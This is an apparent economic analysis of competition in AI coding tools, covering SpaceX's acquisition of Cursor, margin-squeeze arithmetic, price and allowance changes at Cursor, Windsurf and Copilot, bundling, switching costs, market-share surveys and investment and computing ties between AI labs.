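SpaceX pays Anthropic for every token when a programmer picks Claude in Cursor, the editor SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build, but it only has to run its own computers when the programmer picks Grok. Every lab that sells a coding tool has this advantage over independent toolmakers, and it affects what both labs and toolmakers can charge.

### What an independent tool pays

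An independent toolmaker usually charges a flat monthly fee but buys models by the token, often from labs whose own tools compete with it. When customers give agents longer tasks, the toolmaker's costs rise but its revenue does not. Windsurf had this problem in April 2025. According to Cognition's *An Update to Our Pricing*, newer reasoning models were making about four tool calls for each prompt, up from about three. That July, Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) reported that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. GitHub (2026) wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running models for Copilot, whose users could pay the same for a quick question as for an agent session lasting hours.

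Zed, an independent code editor, avoids losing money on heavy users by passing the cost of their model use on to them, which makes their bills unpredictable. In 2025 it halved its subscription to $10 a month, included $5 of model use, and began charging the labs' list prices plus 10% for the rest. A customer who uses $15 worth of models pays $21. If Zed pays list price, the labs get $15 and Zed keeps $6. Zed wrote that it had never planned to build its business on token margins.

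A lab can offer a flat price more safely because extra use costs it much less. IDC argues that a stronger Grok would give SpaceX more control over its costs, while offering several labs' models leaves a tool exposed to those labs' price changes.

### Testing for a margin squeeze

A margin squeeze happens when a supplier charges rivals so much for an input, or its own customers so little, that equally efficient rivals cannot make a profit. Here is an invented example for one user and one month:

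| | Independent tool | Lab's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | $20 |
| Model use | $15 at API prices | $5 to run the model |
| Other costs | $8 | $8 |
| Profit | −$3 | $7 |

The lab's $7 profit does not prove a squeeze, since any company that makes its own input pays less for it than an outside customer would. The usual test is whether the lab's tool would still make money if the lab had to pay the API price. In this example the tool would lose the same $3, so an equally efficient rival could not make a profit at the lab's prices.

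Small changes in the numbers can reverse that result. The independent tool would break even if it negotiated a 20% discount on the $15, as a large toolmaker might, or moved a quarter of the work to a model that costs one-fifth as much. The $15 also has to be an average over everyone who buys the subscription, including people who barely use it. If the true average were $10, the independent tool would earn $2 a user.

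Even a failed test does not show harm if toolmakers can easily buy a similar model from someone else, because the lab then lacks the market power to squeeze them. An authority would also consider how long the prices lasted and whether rivals lost customers or cut investment as a result. A month of introductory prices would matter much less than several years of the same prices.

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a price squeeze does not in itself violate antitrust law if the supplier has no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals and its retail price is not predatory. But European courts treat a squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in its own right.

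Research costs complicate any claim that the lab's $20 price is predatory, meaning too low to cover its costs. The $5 is only the cost of running the model. Anthropic spends about four dollars on research computing for each dollar it spends serving customers. At that ratio, the lab in the example would spend another $20 on research for this user and lose $13. Much of that research is for models the user has not bought yet, so how much of it to count is debatable.

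Toolmakers' plans also include more model use than they charge for. Before the sale, Cursor's $200 Ultra plan included $400 of use at API prices, and its $60 plan included $70, according to Amplifying. Customers who used the full Ultra allowance on other companies' models would have cost Cursor twice what they paid, unless it had large discounts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, observed in July 2025 that Anthropic offered the same deal for Claude Code, with twenty times the use of a $20 plan for $200. The plans show only that Cursor accepted thin or negative margins on its heaviest users. Cursor may have been squeezed, having to match Anthropic's plan while paying Anthropic for the model, but a fast-growing start-up may also accept such margins without any pressure from a supplier.

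### Prices and limits since 2025

The table lists the main changes in monthly prices and included usage, with each tool's owner at the time. The entries for Claude Code and Codex are based on press reports, and the others on company announcements.

| Date | Tool and owner | Price and limit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Windsurf, independent | Pro $15 with 500 prompts; Teams $30 |
| June 2025 | Cursor, independent | Pro: $20 of model use at API prices replaces 500 requests; automatic model choice unlimited |
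| August 2025 | Claude Code, Anthropic | Plans from $20 to $200; weekly limits added to the existing five-hour ones |
| Late 2025 | Codex, OpenAI | Included in ChatGPT plans from $20 to $200, with five-hour and weekly limits |
| September 2025 | Cursor, independent | Automatic model choice starts to use up the monthly allowance |
| March 2026 | Windsurf, Cognition | Pro $20; Teams $40; new $200 plan; daily and weekly quotas replace credits |
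| June 2026 | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft | Pro $10 with $15 of use; Pro+ $39 with $70; Max $100 with $200 |
| June 2026 | Cursor, with SpaceX holding an option to buy it | Teams seats at $40 and $120, with separate allowances for its own and other companies' models |
| September 2026 | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft | Business allowance falls from $30 to $19, Enterprise from $70 to $39 |
| October 2026 | Cursor, SpaceX | New plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200; other companies' models no longer included |

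Cursor's June 2025 pricing change looks small for a typical user. The old 500 requests covered 250 uses of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which counted double, and Cursor estimated that the new $20 allowance covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4. Customers with long agent sessions did much worse, and some received unexpected bills. Cursor apologized and offered refunds for the first three weeks. Truell (2025) said in *Updates to Teams and Auto* that the automatic mode, previously unlimited, would count toward the monthly allowance starting with renewals after 15 September.

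Windsurf's plans cost new customers a third more in 2026 than in 2025. Cognition let existing subscribers keep their old price indefinitely, but not their old credits (*Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans*, 2026). It estimated that Pro users would get 7 to 27 messages a day with the most expensive models, depending on the length of the work. The old 500 prompts came to about 16 a day, although some models used more than one credit per prompt. Users who run out can keep working at no extra charge with Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5.

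Copilot's subscription prices did not change in June 2026, when it began to deduct usage by the token. GitHub (2026) split the usage included for individuals into base credits, which match the subscription price and will not change, and a "flex" part that GitHub can raise or lower. Businesses received larger allowances for three months. After these ended on 31 August, companies paid the same for 37% to 44% less usage, according to calculations in DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). According to its August notice, GitHub paused self-service sign-ups for business plans in the spring and reopened them to new customers from September, but only if they paid for each seat in advance.

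### Grok against other models in Cursor

The table uses Cursor's price list to compare model costs on the same job, the ten-call repair described earlier. It assumes that the server has already stored nine-tenths of the input.

| Model | Cost at list price | Cost on a Teams plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Composer 2.5 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.22 | $0.32 |
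| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.24 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.29 | $0.39 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.47 | $0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.54 | $0.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $1.09 | $1.19 |

Grok 4.7 has a higher list price than several of its rivals. Its stored input costs $0.50 per million tokens, five times as much as Sonnet 5.5's, and agents send mostly stored input. The comparison is rough because the same text can have different token counts in different models, and a better model may need fewer calls.

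The Teams column includes the Cursor Token Rate, the surcharge of $0.25 per million tokens that companies pay to use other labs' models. It adds about 10 cents to the price of the repair, enough to make Sonnet 5.5 more expensive than Grok 4.7. Models that cost less than $0.10 per million tokens of stored input are exempt. Haiku 5.5 is therefore exempt, but Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are not, because they cost exactly $0.10.

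Cursor says the charge pays for search, routing and processing. Requests to Grok presumably need most of those services too, so exempting them favors SpaceX's model. Companies pay the charge even when they connect their own API keys, so they pay SpaceX to use a model they already buy from another company. The charge did not begin with SpaceX's purchase, since Cursor also applies it to the Teams plans it sold before October.

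Grok's larger advantage comes from the subscription, whose weekly allowance now covers only Cursor's own models. Under the new plans, 200 of these repairs a month on Sonnet 5.5 would add about $47 to an individual's bill. On Grok they might add nothing, but customers cannot check this in advance because Cursor does not publish the size of the allowance.

### Subscriptions inside other companies' tools

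Labs sell the same models by the token and through flat subscriptions, which are often far cheaper for heavy users. An independent tool could avoid much of the resulting price disadvantage if its customers could use their subscriptions there. For example, a programmer might use $60 worth of a model each month at API prices, all covered by a $20 subscription. The lab's own tool would cost this person $20. An outside tool that charges $8 to cover its other costs would bring the total to $28 if it could accept the subscription, or $68 if the programmer had to pay API prices.

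In January 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic began blocking outside tools that logged in with Claude subscriptions, including OpenCode, a rival to Claude Code. Anthropic staff said some tools had been disguised as Claude Code, which made faults hard to trace. In April, Anthropic also stopped covering use in OpenClaw, a program that runs agents for long periods, under its subscriptions and told OpenClaw users to pay for extra usage. OpenAI, by contrast, let ChatGPT subscribers use their Codex allowance in OpenCode starting in January.

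Cost is a plausible reason for Anthropic to block outside tools. It sets a flat price on the assumption that most subscribers will use less than their limit, and automated tools can run all day. But a lab could limit that cost by applying the same usage limits everywhere, and blocking a tool entirely also protects the lab's own tool from competition. OpenAI's choice to allow this use suggests that a lab can afford it, at least while it is trying to win programmers from a rival.

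SpaceX makes a similar distinction between its own products and outside tools. Since October, one weekly allowance has covered the Grok apps, Grok Bot and the Cursor editor. The allowance does not cover the Grok API, so an outside tool that offers Grok has to pay by the token.

### How much did ownership change?

The move away from counting requests had little to do with ownership. Cursor made it while independent, Windsurf after its sale to a company that is not a frontier lab, and Copilot eight years after Microsoft bought GitHub. All three companies said they switched because agents made some requests far more expensive than others. Copilot's business allowances shrank in September because an introductory offer ended. Windsurf raised its prices after a change of owner, but only to the level Cursor already charged.

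Cursor gave its Teams customers separate allowances in June 2026 because it had cheaper models. In *Improvements to Teams Pricing* (2026), the company said that Composer 2.5 delivered frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, which let it include more usage for the same $40. Any toolmaker with a cheap model of its own would have reason to do this, although Cursor was already working with SpaceX by then. Before the deal closed, Cursor also launched Cursor Start in India, a plan that cost 649 rupees a month and covered only its own models.

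Cursor had also begun to disclose less before the sale. Customers had known that a Teams seat included $20 of usage of other companies' models. After the July change, fan.zhang (2026) asked about the amount in *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*, and Cursor's staff replied that they did not quote a dollar figure. On 24 August, ten days after SpaceX completed the purchase, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor's documentation for individual plans no longer promised "at least $20".

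Ownership explains the October plans better than it explains the other changes. Customers can still use Copilot's credits and Windsurf's quotas on models from several labs, while SpaceX removed its competitors' models from Cursor's included usage. An independent Cursor might also have cut that allowance as costs rose, but it would have had more to lose, because its customers valued a neutral choice of models. Only SpaceX could have combined the editor with Grok's chatbot and the social network X.

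### Whether the bundle will keep prices low

On 12 October, SpaceXSI, as SpaceX now calls its AI unit, began selling Grok, Cursor, and X as one plan. Smith's *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (2026) describes the aim as a single charge for a company's or programmer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) says the $30 Premium plan includes the benefits of three plans that used to cost $90 together. Whether a new customer saves money depends on which of the three plans they would have bought.

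| What the customer uses | Monthly cost in June 2026 | Monthly cost since 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with its own models | $20 | $30, or $8 with fewer features |
| Cursor with $20 of Claude as well | $20 | $50 |
| Cursor, the Grok chatbot and X's top plan | $90 | $30 |

SpaceXSI promises the person in the top row at least twice the coding usage on its own models for the extra $10, which is at least a third more usage per dollar. Companies pay $30 for a seat that used to cost $40, but they now pay extra for other labs' models from the first request.

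There is a good economic case that bundles like this can lower prices, even apart from removing double margins. Suppose a programmer would pay $25 for an editor and $5 for a chatbot, and a writer would pay the reverse. A company that sells each product for $25 makes one sale of each and earns $50. If it sells both together for $30, each person buys the bundle and the company earns $60. The extra copies cost little beyond the computing they use. In this example the company keeps the whole gain, and customers would benefit only if competition pushed the price below $30.

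The same bundle is hard for a company with only an editor to match. Grok's chatbot alone used to cost $30, so anyone willing to pay that for it now gets the editor free. Some American courts test a bundle by subtracting the entire discount from the price of the product that faces competition, then checking whether the remainder covers that product's cost. The three plans cost $60 less together, and subtracting that from Cursor's old $20 price leaves minus $40. This overstates the problem, since probably few people would have bought all three at full price, but it shows why Zed could struggle to win those customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can respond because they also sell chatbots and coding tools under one subscription.

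SpaceX had tried a more generous bundle in August, when subscribers to its $300 Grok plan got Cursor's $200 Ultra plan at no extra cost, according to the forum thread *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*. In *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid*, a customer who had prepaid $1,920 for a year of Ultra complained that Grok subscribers were getting it free.

Investors' expectations give SpaceX a reason to charge more for Cursor later. Sunil reports that Morgan Stanley expects Cursor to bring in roughly $2.5 billion for SpaceX in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027. New customers and heavier use could supply much of that growth, but if SpaceX were under pressure to reach that figure, it could also reduce what each plan includes. It could do so without announcing a price rise, because the size of the weekly allowance isn't published. Terms can also quickly become more generous.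 In July, Cursor's staff extended a half-price offer on Grok 4.5 by a week and doubled the included usage on every plan, according to *First-party models 'Percentage Pricing'*.

Rivals' prices limit how much SpaceX can charge for Grok. Anthropic charges 20% less for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and 90% less for Haiku 5.5 than for Haiku 4.5 on requests of up to 100,000 tokens. If SpaceX made Grok much more expensive, programmers could pay for those models in the same editor. SpaceX seems more likely to reduce allowances, as happened with Copilot, than to raise subscription prices. Customers on the $8 plan would be least able to respond because they cannot buy other labs' models in the editor.

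## Switching costs and market shares

Customers who dislike a smaller allowance or a higher price can leave a coding tool, but leaving takes work. The more work it takes, the more the tool's owner can worsen its terms before customers leave.

### What a team has to redo

| What the team has built up | What moving involves | Help from open standards |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, which tell an agent how a project works | Copy them and adjust the wording | Good |
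| Connections to bug trackers, databases and other services | Log in and set permissions again | Good |
| Editor extensions and settings | Find versions that work in the new editor | Partial |
| Stored context, such as past sessions and saved notes | Export what the old tool allows, or start again | Little |
| Security approval | Review how the new supplier handles code and data | None |
| Annual contract | Pay for the rest of the term, or wait | None |
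| Habits tuned to one model | Relearn how much detail and checking it needs | None |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, makes an agent's connections to other services portable between coding tools. A team that wants its agent to read a bug tracker sets up a small program, called a server, for that tracker, and any tool that follows the protocol can use it. The tool gets a list of actions from the server, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each, and passes the list to the model. It then carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results. Connecting five tools to eight services would take forty connectors without a standard but only thirteen implementations with one, because each tool and each service has to support the protocol only once.

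Permissions do not move with the connection, so someone has to log in to every service again and decide which actions the new tool may take without approval.

Many tools read instructions from a shared text file called AGENTS.md. Claude Code has used its own version, CLAUDE.md, which can import the shared one. Copying such a file takes seconds, but these files often contain warnings about one model's usual mistakes, which may not help another model.

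The Agent Client Protocol separates the agent from the editor. JetBrains, which makes code editors and its own AI tools, lets programmers use the protocol to add dozens of outside agents, including Cursor, to its editors, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). A programmer can then change agents without changing editors. Extensions are less portable. Editors derived from VS Code can run many of the same extensions, but Microsoft's C and C++ extension stopped working in Cursor.

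Contracts are harder to leave. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), a newsletter for software engineers, found that employers typically pay about $100 to $200 a month per engineer for AI tools, sometimes at a heavy discount in exchange for lock-in. European rules on switching cloud services may soften some of these terms.

Suppose a company has fifty programmers on an annual contract at $150 each a month. Halfway through, it moves them to a rival that charges $120. For six months it pays for both tools, which adds $36,000. If each programmer also loses three days of work at $600 a day, that costs another $90,000. The lower price then saves $18,000 a year, so the company needs seven years to recover the $126,000. But if the new tool made the programmers 2% more productive, the gain would be worth about $132,000 a year, and the company would recover the cost of switching in roughly a year.

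Switching costs protect a tool's owner much better against a slightly cheaper rival than against a better one. SpaceX can probably trim Grok Build's allowances without losing many corporate customers, but it would lose them if the product fell behind its rivals.

### How readily programmers change tools

The best evidence on individual programmers comes from JetBrains, which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It set quotas by region and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide.

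| Tool | Earlier share using it at work | Share in May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |
| JetBrains AI | | 9% |
| OpenCode | | 7% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% (January 2026) | 6% |

In January, 90% of professional developers already used at least one AI tool regularly at work (JetBrains, 2026), so most of this movement must have come from people who changed tools or added one, not from new users.

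The seven shares add up to 110%, so some developers used more than one tool. Claude Code was used by 39% of developers and was the main tool for 31%, so about a fifth of its users relied mainly on something else.

A different survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), shows more overlap. It drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among respondents who used coding agents, 66% used Claude Code and 59% used Copilot, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). At least 25% of these respondents must have used both.

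Copilot's 59% is nearly three times the share JetBrains found. Part of the gap arises because Stack Overflow's figure covers only people who use agents. About two-thirds of the AI users in its survey did, so Copilot's share of all AI users would be about 39%, still almost twice the JetBrains figure. The samples also differ. Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and that the site changed its question about AI use in 2026. JetBrains competes with every other tool in its table.

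Some of the recent switching between suppliers may be temporary. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% by April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). A programmer who moves from autocomplete to an agent has to learn a new way of working anyway, so changing supplier at the same time takes little extra effort. Once most people have settled on an agent, switching again may be harder.

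Large companies already seem to use different tools from small ones. In The Pragmatic Engineer's 2026 survey, 75% of respondents at small start-ups used Claude Code, while Copilot was more common at companies with more than 10,000 employees, where 56% used it. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* attributes the difference to procurement cycles, existing GitHub contracts and IT departments' preference for Microsoft products. This fits PitchBook's view that companies are slow to leave a tool they have built into their procedures, though here that tool is Copilot, and the inertia has held Claude Code back.

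### How businesses buy models

Businesses commonly pay several labs at once. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays invoices, tracks what share of its customers pay each AI supplier. In January 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Among all businesses in the data, 16% paid both, up from 8% a year earlier.

By October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both labs, well above January's 16%. Because that minimum is only 64% of Anthropic's customers, they may still have become less likely to pay OpenAI as well.

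In January, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers. If that monthly rate held for a year, each would lose about 39%. Ramp argued that businesses were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers were no more likely to cancel than Anthropic's. But cancellation rates would not show whether companies were keeping both accounts and moving most of their work from one to the other.

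Ramp's customers are also not typical of all businesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that they are heavily American and that the index counts the firms that pay, not how much they spend. The median firm spent $16.32 on AI per employee in October, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Kharazian estimates that this 1% supplies 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. A lab could therefore lose thousands of small customers with little effect on its revenue, but a few dozen large customers have real bargaining power.

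Okta, which manages employee sign-ins to workplace software, has sign-on data from more than 20,000 organisations. Okta reports that most of them used more than one AI platform in June 2026, and that the share using only one had dropped by 1.2 percentage points since May. The platforms include chatbots and office software, so the data show that companies deal with several AI suppliers, but not that their programmers have several coding tools. Okta sells a "neutral identity layer" for companies with several suppliers.

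Programmers switch most easily on OpenRouter, where software can send each request to a different model. Tunguz (2025) reported from OpenRouter's data that most models there lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month, compared with 50% to 60% for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates exaggerate how often customers leave a lab, because someone who moves to the same lab's newer model also counts as lost, and people who want to switch are more likely to use a routing service.

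### Which market?

Market shares mean little until it is clear which products belong in the market. To decide this, competition authorities often imagine that one company owns every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too small and the authorities add the closest substitutes.

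Suppose one company owned a group of code editors that each cost $20 a month, $10 of which is profit. With 1,000 customers, it would earn $10,000 a month. If it raised the price to $21, it would earn $11 per customer, so its total profit would fall if more than 90 customers left. Programmers moved to terminal agents such as Claude Code in large numbers during 2026, so a market defined as editors alone is very probably too narrow.

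A market of all coding tools is more plausible. API access to models is probably a separate market, because chatbot makers and customer service departments also buy it and have no use for an editor. IDC describes a wider market in which combinations of model and harness, such as Claude with Claude Code, compete and none has a decisive lead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, covers all AI applications that companies buy and puts Microsoft in front. a16z is an investment firm with stakes in many companies that sell such applications, but Okta also found that Anthropic had less than half as many company accounts as Microsoft 365.

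The following figures measure different things, so only shares within a row are comparable.

| What the figure counts | Date | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use the tool at work (JetBrains) | May–July 2026 | Claude Code 39%, Copilot 21%, Codex 16%, Cursor 12% |
| Agent users who use the tool (Stack Overflow) | 2026 | Claude Code 66%, Copilot 59% |
| Businesses that pay the lab (Kharazian) | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
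| Enterprise coding (PitchBook) | Second quarter 2026 | Claude Code 54% |
| Public code changes with an agent's mark (Amplifying) | 1 December 2026 | Claude Code 83%, Cursor and Replit Agent together 11% |

SpaceXAI's share rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, the month it began selling Grok, Cursor and X together. Kharazian calls this breakout growth but does not say whether payments for Cursor count as payments to SpaceXAI. If they began to count when the billing changed, some of the rise came from relabelling existing Cursor customers.

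Claude Code's 83% share of agent activity on GitHub needs the most caution. Amplifying (2026) counted 225.8 million commits and pull requests (records of changes to a project) that agents had visibly made, and Claude Code's share was up from 77% in late August. The count excludes private projects and agents that leave no mark. It also mixes units, because it counts pull requests for Codex, and each of those can contain many commits. More than four-fifths of a sample of recent public pull requests carried no sign of an agent.

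Revenue would normally be the best basis for market shares, but the published figures do not allow a reliable calculation. Cursor's annualized revenue was about $4.6 billion in August and September, while the $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code dates from the second quarter and is probably out of date. Adding toolmakers' revenue to labs' revenue would also count some money twice, because part of what a Cursor customer pays for Claude goes to Anthropic.

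A tool's share of users is also a poor guide to its revenue. Cursor's share of developers fell by a third between January and the summer, while its annualised revenue doubled between February and June, which would make it one of the fastest-growing tools in the industry by revenue. If both figures are right, and the total number of developers hardly changed, Cursor's revenue per user about tripled. It may have lost occasional users and kept companies that run agents all day.

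### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000.

If a buyer with 3% of a market merges with a company that has 20%, their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) goes from 9 + 400 = 409 to 23² = 529, so the index rises by 120. For any two shares *a* and *b*, the increase is 2*ab*. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

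A purely vertical deal leaves the index unchanged because a supplier and its customer have shares of different markets. The effect of SpaceX's purchase of Cursor on the index therefore depends on how the market is defined. If tools and models are separate markets, the only overlap is between Cursor and SpaceX's old terminal tool. With Cursor at about 11% of tools and the terminal tool at a generous 1%, the index would rise by 22. If an authority instead put labs and toolmakers in one market and found that SpaceX had 3% and Cursor 20%, the index would rise by 120.

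The level of the index depends just as much on the data used. Rescaling the seven JetBrains shares to total 100% gives about 2,090, a crude estimate because it ignores smaller tools and counts light and constant users equally. On Amplifying's count of public code, Claude Code alone contributes 83², or nearly 6,900. Both results are above 1,800, but a market at 2,090 has several serious competitors, while one at 6,900 has barely two.

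The main concern about SpaceX and Cursor is how the merged company will treat other labs' models, which neither number measures. The index also treats companies as fully independent, even if one holds shares in another or rents computers to it.

### New tools and open models

Shares matter less when new competitors can enter easily. JetBrains found that OpenCode, an open-source agent without a large company behind it, had reached 7% of professional developers, slightly more than Google's Antigravity, and that 42% of developers had heard of it. Customers were also unusually open to newcomers. In *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools*, Orosz (2026) wrote in February that almost every technology company seemed to be changing its tools. Eighteen months earlier, most had simply bought GitHub Copilot and used ChatGPT.

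Labs still have an advantage. Codex gained 13 percentage points in about half a year, partly because OpenAI included it in ChatGPT subscriptions. Open-source agents also need a model, and a lab can change the terms of access to its models, as Anthropic did when it stopped OpenCode from using Claude subscriptions.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give toolmakers a supply that no lab can cut off. According to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, they now handle 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter for which the type of model is known. Tunguz adds that the lead among them has passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and then to models from other Chinese companies. Their quality has also improved. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, citing a Mozilla report, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57 on a general index of model ability,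 four points behind Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter greatly overstates their share of spending. Leading labs' tokens can cost 10 to 30 times as much as open models', according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). If all closed models on OpenRouter cost ten times as much, the open models' 69% of tokens would account for only about 18% of spending, or about 7% if closed models cost thirty times as much. Free promotions also inflate token counts, as Dataconomy reported of one MiniMax model.

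Most businesses have not moved to open models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that only 6.4% of the companies that spent money on AI used them in August. Ramp counted payments to routing services, which also sell closed models, so it thinks the true figure is lower. The true figure could also be higher, because companies can use open models without paying a routing service, either by running them on their own computers or by using Cursor's Composer, which Cursor built on Moonshot's models.

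Even so, model prices have fallen quickly. Ramp found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer, and by a further 21% in the month before Kharazian wrote in November. Ramp attributes the decline mainly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to companies making cheaper closed models their default, not to open models. So far, competition between the labs has lowered prices more than the threat of customers switching to open models.

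Independent toolmakers are in a weaker position than those customers. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, still accounted for 69.5% of business spending on models in October. A toolmaker that lost access to them could keep working with open models, but it would lack the models businesses spend most on.

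## Stakes and payments between AI companies

Google's Gemini and its coding tool Antigravity compete with Anthropic's Claude and Claude Code, but Google also owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, rents computers to it and has promised it more money. Standard measures of concentration still treat the two as separate competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties give companies an interest in their competitors' success and can make the companies look larger than they are.

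### Who owns part of which lab

Announcements usually combine the money an investor has paid with money it will pay only if the lab meets certain conditions. The table lists the two amounts separately.

| Investor and lab | Paid | Still conditional or unpaid | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | Capped at 12%, plus loans that convert into shares |
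| Google in Anthropic | About $10 billion in 2026, plus earlier purchases | Up to $20 billion or $30 billion (accounts differ) | About 14%, capped at 14.99% |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Part of up to $5 billion | The rest | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Part of up to $10 billion | The rest | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | The rest of $13 billion | About 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds |
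| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion at first | Up to $35 billion | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | Not disclosed | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 | Not disclosed |

Most of the Anthropic terms come from its prospectus, which *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) summarizes. The $18 billion figure for Amazon comes from Amazon's quarterly accounts, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fortune (2026) took Google's percentage from court documents. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind) lists the Microsoft and Nvidia commitments to Anthropic. The OpenAI rows come from company announcements and press reports.

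Fortune reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April and paid $10 billion of it immediately. Anthropic can ask for the rest until December 2030, but Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic had drawn none of the rest by the end of June.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 12% cap because it also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that were supposed to convert into Anthropic shares. The loans have not converted because the new shares would take Amazon over the cap, but their value still rises and falls with Anthropic's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the per-share values at which Amazon carried its holdings at the end of September, which imply about 3.5 billion shares in total. Anthropic had roughly 16.4 billion shares, judging by the price and valuation of its May funding round, so Amazon's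 financial interest was probably about a fifth of the company.

The same investors also hold stakes in the companies that make coding tools. Google has been a shareholder in SpaceX since 2015. Google and Nvidia joined Cursor's November 2025 funding round, so unless they sold beforehand, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave them SpaceX shares. A start-up fund run by OpenAI led Cursor's first funding round in 2023, three years before OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor.

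### Computing contracts

The labs' promises to buy computing are much larger than the investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the best available figures for it are in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of announced contracts.

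| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Can the buyer leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Anthropic, from Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Anthropic, from Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
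| Anthropic, from SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| OpenAI, from Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, from Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, from Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's rent under its contract with SpaceX rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, according to an October Anthropic filing cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Reports often give the rent as $1.25 billion a month, the figure in SpaceX's May prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the companies have amended their agreements several times since then.

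Anthropic may never pay the full $120.5 billion, because either company can cancel the two agreements with 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December onward, depending on how the two agreements divide the rent.

According to SpaceX's accounts, an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the same quarter, which fits Bloomberg's report.

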